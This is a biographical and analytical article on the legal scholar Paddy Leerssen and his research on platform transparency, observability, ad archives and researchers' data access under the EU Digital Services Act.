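# Paddy Leerssen: career and work on platform transparency

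## Education, posts and collaborators

Paddy Leerssen is a Dutch legal scholar who studies how law can hold social media platforms accountable for what they show users and what they hide from them. He is best known for his work on transparency, meaning what platforms should have to disclose about the software that ranks their content, and to whom. Much of this work concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's regulation on online intermediaries, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Since 1 September 2026 he has been assistant professor in platform regulation at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). He also co-leads the DSA Observatory, a research project at the institute that studies how the regulation works in practice.

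### Education and posts

Leerssen has a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) from Maastricht and master's degrees (LL.M.) from the University of Amsterdam and Harvard Law School. IViR's profile, *Mr. P.J. Leerssen*, lists them without years. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Seeing What Others Are Seeing* (2023), he writes that the whole dissertation is in a sense the result of algorithmic ranking. As a student in Maastricht who was becoming interested in internet governance, he kept finding IViR's website at the top of his Google results, concluded that the institute was the place to be, and applied for its master's programme in Amsterdam.

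His early publications give a rough idea of the dates. The University of Amsterdam's list of his work starts in 2014 with a fifteen-author position paper on access to data, which several IViR researchers co-wrote. In 2015 he published an article of his own, "Cut Out By The Middle Man", on how blocking and banning by social networks affects free speech in the EU. His interest in platforms' power to exclude speakers therefore predates the European Commission's proposal for the DSA by about five years.

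After Harvard, he spent 2017–2018 as a research fellow at Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, where he remains a non-resident fellow. He then returned to IViR for a doctorate and defended his dissertation on 12 April 2023. It consists of five journal articles, an introduction and a conclusion. In it, he argues that the law should focus less on getting platforms to explain their algorithms and more on getting data about what they actually show. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher and edited the Dutch journal *Mediaforum* from 2023 to 2025. He also advised the Commission on researchers' access to platform data from July 2022 to January 2024.

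IViR announced that Leerssen would become assistant professor "from September 1st" without giving the year, which must be 2026. He still introduced himself as a postdoc in *The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast of 15 February 2026, and the announcement appears in IViR's staff news next to notices about other people who arrived in September. Profiles on the websites of Stanford CIS and the policy news site Tech Policy Press, both titled *Paddy Leerssen*, still describe him as a postdoctoral researcher. In the new post, he continues his work for the Observatory and joins Democratic Digital Transformation, a research initiative on law, online platforms and democracy.

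### The institute and the Observatory

IViR has about 30 researchers. Most are lawyers, but the University of Amsterdam's *Staff members* page also mentions economists, communication scientists, social scientists and philosophers. It adds that many of the staff sit on national and international advisory bodies. The mix of disciplines is relevant to Leerssen's work, which draws on media studies and includes one empirical study of journalists.

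IViR launched the DSA Observatory in January 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the law. The Observatory describes its first aim as supplying independent scientific input while the EU institutions were still debating the text. Leerssen was on the core team with Joris van Hoboken, Natali Helberger and others. After the EU adopted the law, the project turned to implementation and enforcement. The Observatory states its point of view in the programme for *The DSA and Platform Regulation Conference* (2026), which presents fundamental rights and democratic values as a means to "confront platform power". Its funders include the Open Society Foundations, the Civitates initiative and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, and the programme lists no platform among them. The Observatory also contributes to a network of four Dutch universities with money from the Dutch education ministry.

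Tech Policy Press describes Leerssen as one of the project's leads, closely involved in organising its blog, conference and summer course. The blog publishes legal analysis and reports from practice, often by outsiders. Recent contributors include Oliver Marsh, who wrote about AlgorithmWatch's attempts to obtain data under the DSA, and Marie-José Garot, who wrote about how EU judges have dealt with the counting of a platform's users. The week-long summer course covers European platform regulation for academics and professionals. Leerssen has organised it every year since 2023 with van Hoboken and, at different times, Ilaria Buri and John Albert.

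The conference shows how fast the field has grown. The first took place on 15 and 16 February 2024, just before the DSA took full effect, and Leerssen led the organisation of the second day's plenary programme. Jahangir recalls nearly 200 participants and nearly 40 papers. The second, on 16 and 17 February 2026, received roughly twice as many submissions, and the organisers accepted a hundred papers. Leerssen gave one of the two keynotes, "Shareholders' Values: Platform Regulation and Tech Oligarchy", on a subject he took up after his doctorate.

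He told Jahangir that the biggest change between the two meetings was that researchers now had decisions, reports and lawsuits to study, not just the text of the law. He was gloomier about the political climate. At the first conference, he said, one of the main questions researchers and civil society asked the Commission was how it would protect free speech. Since then, US politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship, in terms he considers exaggerated and in bad faith. His impression is that the attacks have backfired, because people who might have criticised the law now hold back for fear of legitimising them.

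### Collaborators

Natali Helberger and Claes de Vreese supervised the doctorate, and Tarlach McGonagle was co-supervisor. Helberger is a professor of law and digital technology at Amsterdam and, according to Tech Policy Press (*Natali Helberger*), a member of IViR's executive board. The dissertation's normative starting point is "cooperative responsibility", an idea she developed with Jo Pierson and Thomas Poell. On this view, platforms, users, governments and civil society have to secure public values on platforms together, because no single party can do it alone. The law should create the conditions in which users and civil society can take part, and binding rules remain necessary because self-regulation by platforms has failed.

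De Vreese guided what Leerssen calls his first forays into empirical communications research. In 2016, before the doctorate, Leerssen, McGonagle and R. Maalderink compiled best practices on protecting journalists for a Council of Europe workshop in Strasbourg. In the acknowledgements, Leerssen calls McGonagle a coach and mentor throughout his academic career.

A dissertation made of articles raises the question of who wrote what, and Leerssen answers it on a separate page. He is the sole author of five of the seven chapters. The two joint chapters both deal with ad archives, the public databases of advertisements that platforms have carried:

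| Chapter | Co-authors | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3, on the promises and pitfalls of ad archives | Jef Ausloos, Brahim Zarouali, Helberger, de Vreese | All four contributed to the concept, research and review; Ausloos and Zarouali also helped with early drafts. Leerssen alone wrote the final text. |
| 4, on journalists' use of Facebook's archive | Tom Dobber, Helberger, de Vreese | Dobber assisted in the research and calculated how far the people coding news articles agreed with each other; Helberger and de Vreese contributed to the concept, research and review. |

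The legal and theoretical argument is Leerssen's own, but the empirical chapter depended on skills he was still learning. He acknowledges this when he thanks Dobber for guidance "in the ways of quantitative empirical research".

Ausloos shared an office with Leerssen and became, in Leerssen's words, "something of an academic big brother". They also worked together outside the dissertation. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch commissioned them and Helberger to write a report on platforms and transparency, which is listed in the University of Amsterdam's fuller profile, *Mr. P.J. (Paddy) Leerssen LLM*. In March 2023 the two organised a meeting in Amsterdam on researchers' access to data under the DSA. Leerssen also wrote "Facts and Where to Find Them" (2020) with Daphne Keller, an American specialist in platform law. The chapter covers empirical research into platforms and content moderation and was written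 for a Cambridge University Press volume on social media and democracy.

Since his doctorate, Leerssen's closest collaborators have come from the Observatory. Van Hoboken, a professor of information law, sat on his doctoral committee. Van Hoboken's own doctorate was on search engines and freedom of expression, according to CPDP's speaker page, *Joris van Joboken* [sic]. The think tank CERRE says in *Joris van Hoboken* that he runs the Observatory. He and Leerssen wrote a legal study of a minimum age for social media, which IViR (2026) published on 18 June. The Dutch coalition agreement calls for an enforceable European minimum age of 15 for as long as social media are not safe enough, but does not say how to put this into law. The study sets out the child protection rules that already apply in the Netherlands, the fundamental rights at stake, and recent policy in Australia and France. In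 the autumn of 2026, the university also listed the two as consultants for in-house DSA training at the Authority for Consumers and Markets, a Dutch regulator that applies the DSA.

Leerssen began working on procedure with Anna van Duin. In December 2023 they organised a workshop on what the out-of-court bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms could learn from consumer law. They and van Hoboken then studied private enforcement, meaning lawsuits by users or organisations rather than action by regulators. The Luminate Foundation supported their research with two grants, in 2024 and 2026. The main results are a 2025 report, with I.S. Toepoel as a fourth author, and a 2026 article in the *European Review of Private Law*. John Albert, an associate researcher at the Observatory, works with Leerssen mostly on data access. They held an expert workshop in November 2024, wrote the report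 on it, and organised a webinar in March 2026 on researchers' first experiences with data access requests.

### Recommender systems and the Digital Services Act

The main software involved is the recommender system, which a platform uses to select and rank the content each user sees, such as TikTok's For You page or YouTube's recommended videos. Put simply, the system gathers candidate items, uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to watch, click or reply, and puts the most promising items first. It then uses the user's response in later estimates. Leerssen uses the term broadly to include "trending" lists, search functions within a platform, and advertising, which he treats as paid priority in the ranking. He excludes independent search engines such as Google Search and the systems that news organisations run on their own sites.

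Leerssen opens his dissertation with a case that shows why a lawyer should care about ranking. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg decided that Facebook's 2.1 billion users should see less news and more from people they knew. Facebook said this would be good for people's well-being. Leerssen suggests that Facebook may also have expected publishers who lost free reach to buy more advertising, or less news to mean less controversy over disinformation. He does not prove either motive, and his point does not depend on them. One company could change what news a large part of the world saw by adjusting a ranking, and outsiders could not check why it did so or what effect it had.

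Ranking serves two purposes, curation and moderation, which the law treats differently. Curation means selecting and ordering items by their relevance to a user. Moderation means detecting and sanctioning items that break the law or, far more often, the platform's own rules, such as bans on nudity or spam. Recommender systems began as curation tools, but platforms increasingly use them for moderation too, by ranking items lower instead of removing them. A user whose post reaches almost nobody sees the same result whether the system predicted that few people would care for it (curation) or the platform classed it as disinformation and cut its reach (moderation).

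For two decades EU law did little to regulate how platforms ran their services. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 treated them as intermediaries with limited liability for what their users posted, and dealt mainly with unlawful content. The Digital Services Act keeps the limited liability and adds duties about how platforms operate. Platforms must set out their moderation rules in their terms and conditions, give users a way to report illegal content, and send a statement of reasons to users whose content they restrict. Users can contest these decisions by complaining to the platform or to an out-of-court body.

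The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the DSA's term for broad harms such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors. They must also submit to independent audits, keep a public ad archive and give researchers access to data. The media scholar Bruns (2026) puts the number of designated services at about 25 in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference keynote by Katrin Weller. The most recent additions, in August 2026, were Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It is less certain how much the risk duties achieve. Albert told Jahangir that auditors mostly find platforms compliant, even though the auditors also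 observe that platforms' measures do not clearly match the risks they have identified.

The European Commission designates the very large services and is their main supervisor. National regulators oversee the smaller ones and have a secondary role in supervising large platforms based in their country.

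## Observability instead of explaining the algorithm

Early European rules on recommender systems mostly required platforms to explain them. Germany's State Media Treaty of 2020, for instance, requires platforms to disclose their criteria for ranking and personalisation where users can easily find them. Leerssen criticises this approach because he thinks lawmakers should first make sure that outsiders can find out what a platform recommended, and only then ask why. He first made this argument in *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (2020), a review of European transparency proposals. He expanded it in his dissertation and then used it to assess the DSA in *Outside the Black Box* (2024).

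### What a description of the algorithm leaves out

Users and operators shape a feed along with the algorithm. Users upload the items the system selects from, and their reactions steer its later choices. Its recommendations in turn shape what people watch and expect. Leerssen illustrates this with Rebecca Lewis's 2018 study of far-right content on YouTube, which emphasised the role of networks of creators whose guest appearances and referrals led viewers to gradually more extreme material. A full account of YouTube's ranking software would not have mentioned those networks. Operators also keep intervening. YouTube stated in 2019 that it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in a single year.

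In a 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Leerssen compared the problem to investigating a traffic accident. Investigators look at the car's specifications, but also at the traffic and whether the driver had been drinking. He added that nobody had programmed Facebook's algorithm to reward disinformation or racism, and that such effects come from the interaction between the software and its users. This account of the causes does not clear the platform of responsibility, because a company that optimises for engagement has chosen to do so and has the data to see what its users then engage with.

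If the result depends on all these people, a description of the software is not enough to tell what it showed to whom. For Leerssen, this makes recommender systems more opaque than the usual "black box". When a court uses a secret algorithm to help set sentences, the sentences themselves are still public. Anyone can buy a newspaper and see what its editors put on the front page. Personalised feeds have no such shared record, because each user sees only their own feed.

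Outside researchers have tried to compile their own records of what platforms show users. Before the 2017 German election, the Datenspende ("data donation") project recruited more than 4,000 volunteers to track the results Google gave them. Leerssen regards even the most ambitious of these projects as snapshots. Platforms can also obstruct them, as Facebook did when it cited its terms of service to block a data-collection tool of the news organisation ProPublica. In the dissertation's conclusion, Leerssen recalls a 2016 photograph of a large audience in virtual reality headsets, with Mark Zuckerberg the only person not wearing one. He suggests that social media already work like this, with only the platform able to see across everyone's feeds.

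Records of outcomes, such as which videos YouTube recommended most often yesterday in the Netherlands or to teenagers, are also simpler and far less sensitive than explanations of the algorithm. A detailed explanation could help spammers evade the algorithm and might reveal trade secrets or, if engineers developed the system from user profiles, personal data. Lawmakers who want that much detail therefore tend to reserve it for regulators and approved researchers.

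Leerssen proposed giving the public real-time access to such information through a website and an API, which lets other software fetch data in bulk. The records would cover only posts above a certain popularity and would anonymize audience data. They would also list cases in which staff or outside fact-checkers had lowered a post's ranking. Platforms defend secrecy about removals by saying that the removed material is unfit for publication, but that reason doesn't apply to posts they leave online.

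Public access has advantages over access for a select group of experts, even though the experts could see more. Someone has to choose the experts, and the choice can be disputed. When Facebook took on the Daily Caller, a conservative American website, as a fact-checking partner, critics accused the site of spreading disinformation itself. The partnership ended in November 2019. Restricted access could also exclude the many journalists and activists who have no institution to vouch for them. Public records would also let people check on regulators, which matters to Leerssen because a government with a say in ranking could use it for censorship or propaganda.

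Leerssen acknowledges that public records will always be less detailed than the data a vetted researcher can get, because they must be safe even in malicious hands. They might show that a system recommends one group's posts less often, but not prove that the system discriminates. In 2020 he called the benefits "still largely speculative".

### Rieder and Hofmann's concept

Leerssen uses "observability" in the sense set out by Bernhard Rieder, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and Jeanette Hofmann of the Berlin Social Science Center in *Towards platform observability* (2020). Leerssen cited their unpublished manuscript in his own 2020 article, and they thanked him for his comments. He had already shifted his focus from algorithms to outcomes when he made their concept central to his later work.

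Part of their case against "opening the black box" is technical. A spam filter that learns from users' labels gives every word in a message some weight, so no single factor explains why it rejected a particular email. YouTube uses separate models to pick candidate videos and to rank them. Even in small companies, staff can struggle to say exactly where "the algorithm" is.

One of the three principles Rieder and Hofmann propose is to "expand the normative and analytical horizon". Platforms hold data on housing, transport and shopping as well as on speech, and a society without access to these data loses a means of learning about itself. Researchers should therefore study how platforms affect the public interest broadly, not only whether an algorithm is biased.

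Another is to "observe platform behaviour over time", because an occasional audit may describe a system that has since changed. They name four routes: agreements with researchers, interfaces built for accountability, interfaces built for software developers, and scraping, which collects data automatically from the pages users see. Their clearest example is from outside social media: German petrol stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, and the public can follow the prices on the web and in apps.

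The remaining principle is to "strengthen capacities for collaborative knowledge creation". Data are of little use to people who lack the money, skills and computing power to analyse them, so Rieder and Hofmann also want long-term funding and perhaps a European platform observatory.

Leerssen accepts this programme but disputes part of the case for the word "observability". Rieder and Hofmann prefer it because it draws attention to the work of observing, and so to the choices that shape any disclosure. Leerssen replies that "transparency" is, if anything, the better metaphor for this, since it describes looking through a material that can distort the view. He sees a different merit in their term, which lets observers look both inside the box and around it, at the people who use it.

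Leerssen's emphasis on access differs from Rieder and Hofmann's, and this difference matters more in practice. Rieder and Hofmann want to open platforms' data to "qualified external actors", with who qualifies decided separately for each platform. Leerssen puts much more emphasis on records that anyone can use. In the dissertation, Leerssen also sees a purpose for observability beyond regulation. It could let people with different feeds find out what others are seeing and respond to it, without everyone having to see the same things. Political campaigners, for example, have used ad archives to study their opponents' messages.

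In the 2024 article, Leerssen contrasts the two approaches by content, audience and format:

| | Explaining the algorithm | Observability |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The algorithm's criteria and reasoning: why? | Outcomes, decisions and how people use the system: what? |
| Main audience | Individual users and businesses on the platform | Regulators, academics, journalists and the wider public |
| Format | Statements and periodic reports | Databases and APIs, ideally in real time |
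| Example in the DSA | "Main parameters" of recommender systems (Article 27) | Ad archives (Article 39) |

### Ranking code and "main parameters"

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, say why some count for more than others, and describe any options users have to change them. Leerssen expects little from this, because a text that every user can follow has to simplify so much that it no longer meaningfully describes the algorithm.

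In 2023 Twitter, now X, went further than Article 27 demands by publishing code for its ranking algorithm. According to Leerssen, the release answered some basic questions about the system's architecture but mostly confirmed that the company used methods specialists already knew. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented that "releasing the code isn't that revealing". Outsiders would learn even less from a few sentences in the terms and conditions, where Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommender systems.

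The example supports Leerssen on the question he cares about most, since nobody could learn from the code alone which posts X had spread that week. It is weaker evidence against explanation in general, because it concerns only one company. A plain one-sentence explanation may also be enough for a user who only wants to know whether following an account changes their feed.

Leerssen does not want to scrap rules that require platforms to explain their algorithms. If a platform announces a change under Article 27, researchers can look for its effect on what people see. His dissertation describes knowledge of outcomes as a first step towards explanation, and he does not claim that it is a sufficient replacement for explanation.

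### Ad archives as a working example

In practice, observability has gone furthest in advertising. Advertisers on a personalised platform can show different messages to different groups, and people outside a group may never learn what it was told. Since 2018 the large platforms have published archives of political advertisements, at first mostly on their own initiative. Leerssen and four colleagues examined these archives in a 2019 article, which became a chapter of the dissertation. At the time, only Canada and the state of Washington had binding rules on such archives.

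The article's case for ad archives rests on two uses. Regulators can monitor whether advertisers and platforms follow the rules. Journalists, academics and civil society groups can respond publicly to messages they would otherwise have missed, including ones that break no law. For both uses, it is enough to know what an advertisement contained, who bought it, what instructions the buyer gave and who saw it, without an explanation of how the platform's software matched it to a person.

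The voluntary archives fell short in three respects, as Leerssen explains:

- **Scope.** Platforms decided which advertisements counted as political, and they were not good at it. An archive built on their classification repeats their mistakes and gives outsiders no way to find what is missing. Leerssen therefore prefers archives of all advertisements.
- **Identity.** Buyers can disguise themselves. In April 2019, for example, *The Guardian* reported that staff of the political strategist Lynton Crosby's firm had secretly run seemingly grassroots Brexit advertisements on Facebook. An archive that simply repeats what buyers enter will repeat the deception, so platforms may need a legal duty to verify it.
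- **Targeting.** The archives left out how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Full disclosure is difficult here, because the targeting may itself rely on personal data.

Article 39 DSA deals with all three, though not equally well. Very large platforms must now archive every advertisement they carry, which removes the argument over what is political. They must state on whose behalf it ran and who paid, but a late amendment requires only "reasonable efforts" to make this information accurate and complete, not a guarantee. They must also give statistics on the audience reached and the main parameters used for targeting, a phrase whose meaning Leerssen lists among the DSA's open questions.

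The article also requires archives to let users search by several criteria at once and retrieve data through an API. This addresses a weakness of the voluntary archives. Researchers at Mozilla had found Facebook's API so buggy that they considered it effectively unusable.

### What journalists did with Facebook's archive

A public archive has no fixed purpose, so it may go unused. In "News from the Ad Archive", Leerssen and three co-authors studied journalists' use of Facebook's Ad Library. They analysed the content of news reports that mentioned the Library, using a coding protocol developed through a pilot study, and interviewed journalists about their work with it. The study compared the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany.

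Journalists had used the Library repeatedly, more often in the US and UK than in the Netherlands and Germany, where political advertising is less common. Some stories exposed possible breaches of the law or contractual rules, and others described how campaigns tailored their messages to particular groups. A substantial part of the coverage, however, discussed the Library itself without using its data. The most specialised journalists still scraped Facebook independently to supplement and check the archive's data.

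The results show that a public record can attract users whom nobody had selected in advance, which is central to Leerssen's case. They are weaker evidence of consequences, because a news story about a possible violation does not necessarily lead to a sanction, or even to a change in how the platform behaves. The method also misses journalists who used the Library without saying so, since it covers only reports that mention it. The study tested a voluntary tool from one company, so its results do not show how well the archives under Article 39 work.

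The bigger limit is that advertising is only part of what people see. Leerssen notes that the DSA has no equivalent of the ad archive for ordinary posts. For those, it offers the explanation required by Article 27 and, for researchers, the access rights in Article 40.

### Posts that are neither public nor private

Extending the model to ordinary posts raises privacy problems, because someone who posts a holiday photograph, unlike an advertiser who has paid to reach strangers, usually has not thought of it as a publication. Lawmakers avoided this problem with the DSA's statement of reasons database. Platforms must send the European Commission the statements they give users about content restrictions, and the Commission publishes them in searchable form. By early 2024 the database already held more than four billion statements.

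To protect privacy, the entries do not contain or link to the restricted content. A reader can learn that a platform restricted a post as hate speech, on what legal or contractual ground and in which territory, but cannot see the post to judge whether the platform was right. In Leerssen's view, the database therefore only reproduces the platforms' own findings and falls short of true observability.

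He proposes that intimate images shared without consent should stay out of any public record, but sees a much stronger case for disclosure when a platform labels a politician's post as disinformation or stops a commercial creator from earning money on a controversial subject. Links would be useless for content that has disappeared, but they would let outsiders examine decisions to demote, label or demonetise posts that remain online.

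Public content is hard to define. Some technically private groups are so large that they work like public forums, and many public posts are meant for a few friends. Leerssen suggests starting from the thresholds that some research APIs already apply, such as a minimum number of followers or views. CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking how public posts spread, also had its own definitions of public pages and influential figures.

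Thresholds protect obscure users, but they do little for a private person whose post goes viral against their will, and they would hide a small extremist community that researchers might have good reason to study. Leerssen had already conceded in 2020 that giving access only to public content does not solve every problem, because a database makes that content searchable and measurable in new ways. He proposes principles for weighing such cases and expects that turning them into workable rules will take considerable time and effort.

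### Transparency as an excuse

Legal scholars such as David Pozen and Monika Zalnieriute have warned that disclosure can take the place of binding rules, a criticism of transparency policy as a whole that also applies to observability. Ad archives, Leerssen's best example of observability, seem to have been used this way already. He recounts that in 2020 Commissioner Thierry Breton cited their transparency as a reason not to adopt the European Parliament's more far-reaching proposal to ban targeted advertising, though Leerssen calls this evidence anecdotal.

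He replies that data access should support binding rules, not replace them. Rieder and Hofmann likewise call observation "a companion to regulation". But Leerssen also resists judging data access by the number of fines it produces. Research can prompt a platform to change a policy before a regulator acts, and the possibility of scrutiny may deter misconduct. He therefore treats independent research as valuable in itself and wants only a loose link between data access and enforcement.

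This is a reasonable account of how research influences policy, but it makes it hard to test whether observability succeeds. If the main effects are indirect and partly invisible, a useful archive may look much like a neglected one from outside. Leerssen recognises this difficulty and calls for more empirical work on how people use such tools, like the work he and his colleagues did on the Ad Library.

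At the end of the 2020 article, Leerssen wrote that meaningful transparency might be a false hope as long as companies run these systems for profit, and that cooperative or public ownership might become necessary. Even under such ownership, he added, outsiders would need to see what the systems recommended.

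## Researchers' access to platform data

Some research needs data that are too sensitive for a public record, such as what individual users saw or how a platform's staff decided to treat a post. Before the DSA, researchers had no general right to such data and depended on what platforms chose to give them. Leerssen has written about this problem since 2020.

### What outsiders could learn about moderation

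In *Facts and Where to Find Them*, Keller and Leerssen reviewed the evidence on how platforms remove content. They found that the evidence was growing, but that most sources could mislead.

The most familiar source is the transparency report, which more than seventy companies published. These reports typically count removal requests and give the share that the platform granted. Because they contain only totals, researchers cannot use them to check whether the platform judged the requests correctly. Companies are also hard to compare, because one may count notices while another counts the items listed in them, and a single notice can list any number of items.

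Reports that platforms are legally required to publish can still be incomplete. Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, YouTube reported complaints about more than 250,000 items in the second half of 2018, while Facebook reported complaints about 1,048. According to Keller and Leerssen, this was probably because Facebook's complaint form was harder to find. Facebook also removed millions of items under its own rules and left them out of the report. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting.

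Official success rates had a different flaw, because they only showed how often platforms agreed with the organisations that reported content. Under the EU's voluntary code on hate speech, platforms removed 28% of the items that expert organisations reported in the first review and 59% in the second. The Commission called this "important progress", but the organisations may simply have become better at predicting what platforms would remove.

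The best source was Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown notices, because researchers could read the notices and often still visit the pages concerned. The law professor Eugene Volokh used it to find that people had forged court orders to make Google remove search results. Another team found questionable legal claims in 28% of the copyright notices it sampled from Google's web search. But Lumen depends on companies choosing to share their notices. Most of its material comes from Google and concerns US copyright, so researchers can learn little from it about how platforms apply their own rules on hate speech or nudity.

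Some researchers ran experiments instead. In one, they posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, and then complained that it infringed copyright. Most of the companies tested in such experiments took the text down. Researchers can use these tests to find careless removals, but not to measure how common they are. The available sources also could not settle whether platforms remove more posts by minorities or by conservatives. Keller and Leerssen argue that researchers would need representative data on individual decisions to answer that question.

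### Scraping and voluntary schemes

Researchers could get better data by scraping it, but platforms could forbid this. In October 2020 Facebook told New York University to stop its Ad Observatory, for which more than 6,000 volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Leerssen and the legal scholars Amélie Heldt and Matthias Kettemann discussed the dispute in *The Sorrows of Scraping for Science*, a 2020 post on Verfassungsblog.

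The three acknowledged that Facebook was in a difficult position. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, the company reached an arrangement with the US Federal Trade Commission that may have obliged it to stop outsiders from scraping. They also pointed to Clearview AI, which had scraped three billion pictures of social media users for facial recognition. Its technique was superficially the same as the researchers', but the researchers had a different purpose, the consent of volunteers, and safeguards. A rule based only on technique would not account for these differences.

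Facebook's alternative was Social Science One, a partnership with American academics that began in 2019 and promised vetted researchers confidential access. It ran into long delays, which Facebook blamed on privacy law. In December 2019 the project's European advisers complained that they were "mostly left in the dark". But one participant, the media researcher Cornelius Puschmann, said the project had improved access a lot.

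Leerssen had already addressed the privacy argument with Ausloos and Pim ten Thije in *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020), a 109-page report for AlgorithmWatch. They drew on models from other sectors, including the European pollution register, which makes companies disclose emissions they have reason to hide, and the Finnish agency Findata, which gives researchers access to health data within data protection law. As AlgorithmWatch summarises it, the report recommends binding disclosure duties and an independent EU body that would sit between platforms and researchers, verify the data and run secure facilities for analysing them. The Finnish case is good evidence that privacy law leaves room for research access. The pollution register is less comparable, because emissions fit a standard form and researchers want many kinds of platform data.

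### "Sword without a shield?"

Leerssen assessed the right of access in Article 31 of the Commission's DSA proposal in *Platform research access in Article 31 of the Digital Services Act* (2021), which he subtitled "Sword without a shield?". He called it highly ambitious and, to his knowledge, the first legislative framework of its kind. The draft gave regulators the power to make platforms disclose data (the sword) but did not protect researchers from platforms that obstructed the researchers' own data collection (the shield). A month before the paper appeared, Facebook had suspended the NYU researchers' accounts.

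He considered scraping necessary even if Article 31 worked. Researchers were already scraping, whereas disclosure rules might take years or decades to succeed. Scraping also let them check official data, and had uncovered political advertisements missing from platforms' disclosures. He accepted that platforms should still be able to act against unlawful or unethical scraping.

Leerssen also criticised the DSA's data access rules themselves. Researchers could not apply for data and had to rely on regulators to request it for them. He got the impression that the Commission wanted to "outsource regulatory monitoring burdens to universities". Platforms could object that access would endanger "confidential information, in particular trade secrets", even though such a law exists to open up confidential information. He cited the platform policy expert Mathias Vermeulen, who argued that researchers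 who could guarantee confidentiality should get access to trade secrets on the same terms as the DSA's auditors.

He was less sure about the draft's restriction to university academics. The restriction shut out journalists and NGOs, but universities are easier to accredit, and a wider definition might let in copyright lobbyists or financial analysts whose requests would crowd out public-interest research. He thought a fast procedure could serve more kinds of applicants, while a slow one should put academics first. He therefore objected mainly to setting such a detailed definition before anyone knew how the system would work.

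Article 40 of the final law addressed several of these criticisms. Researchers can apply for access themselves, no longer need a proven record of expertise, and may work for some organisations other than universities. A new paragraph, 40(12), gives a wider group of researchers access to public data. Platforms can still object to requests on the grounds of confidential information, and researchers must still study systemic risks.

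Article 40(12) does not mention scraping, so it is open to dispute whether it also provides the shield. Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) treats the law as allowing researchers to scrape public data, while *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) calls the legal status of scraping unclear.

### The two routes in Article 40

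Researchers who want non-public data must become "vetted researchers" under Article 40(4). Ireland's media regulator, which handles many of these applications because most very large platforms have their EU base there, explains the procedure in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the platform's.
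2. If they apply at home, that regulator makes a first assessment and forwards the file. The regulator in the platform's country always takes the decision.
3. Within 80 working days, it either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request.
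5. The platform then provides access by the date in the request, either by transferring the data or through a secure environment in which researchers can analyse the data but may be unable to take them away.

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data, protect it, and publish their results free of charge. They do not have to work in the EU. Approval covers one project and one team. The researchers may not share the data even with peer reviewers, which makes it harder for others to check their findings.

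Under Article 40(12), researchers request public data directly from the platform, and a regulator cannot make the request for them. They must meet similar conditions on independence, funding, security and need, but they do not have to belong to a research organisation.

| | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator in the platform's country | The platform |
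| Who qualifies | Members of research organisations, which can include NGOs that do scientific research | Also researchers without such an affiliation, for example at other NGOs |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU and assessing platforms' measures against them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |
| Platform's objections | It does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information | No separate list, but it can reject applicants who do not meet the conditions |
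| Speed | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, with possible extension | "Without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible |

### Systemic risks and free inquiry

On both routes, researchers must connect their project to a systemic risk. In 2021 Leerssen asked why the legislator had not simply allowed scientific or public-interest research. To him, the restriction seemed to treat access as a means of enforcing the DSA, although scientists have many other reasons to study platforms. He expected many researchers to qualify anyway, because the category is so broad that it covers even fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression. He still thought they should not have to go through this "box-ticking" exercise.

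Later work supports the practical half of his reply. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) find that the definition leaves room for research on subjects including misinformation, political networks and algorithmic amplification. Their finding does less to answer the objection of principle. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG published an argument that Article 40 ignores most disciplines and favours research that treats platforms as suspected causes of social problems. A linguist who wanted to use posts to trace how slang spreads would have to connect the research to a risk or go without the data.

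CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, from an Argentine centre for research on freedom of expression, warns that researchers will stretch the idea of systemic risk to obtain data, and that authorities could then use the same broad readings against platforms. CELE suggests interpreting the term separately for data access and for platforms' risk duties. That would protect legal certainty, but the same term would then mean different things in one law.

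### Advising the Commission

Leerssen wrote in 2021 that the detailed rules the Commission would later adopt "could make or break" the access regime. His advisory work for the Commission, which ended in January 2024, covered those rules. The rules are a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it.

The European Commission asked for evidence between 25 April and 31 May 2023 and received 133 responses. Albert (2024) notes in *Researcher access to platform data* that Leerssen wrote the 33-page summary, *Call for evidence on the Delegated Regulation on data access* (2023). According to the Commission's *Summary report on the call for evidence on the Delegated Regulation* (2023), respondents wanted a standard application procedure and clearer criteria for vetting. Many also asked what exactly platforms owed researchers under Article 40(12), which the delegated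 act does not cover.

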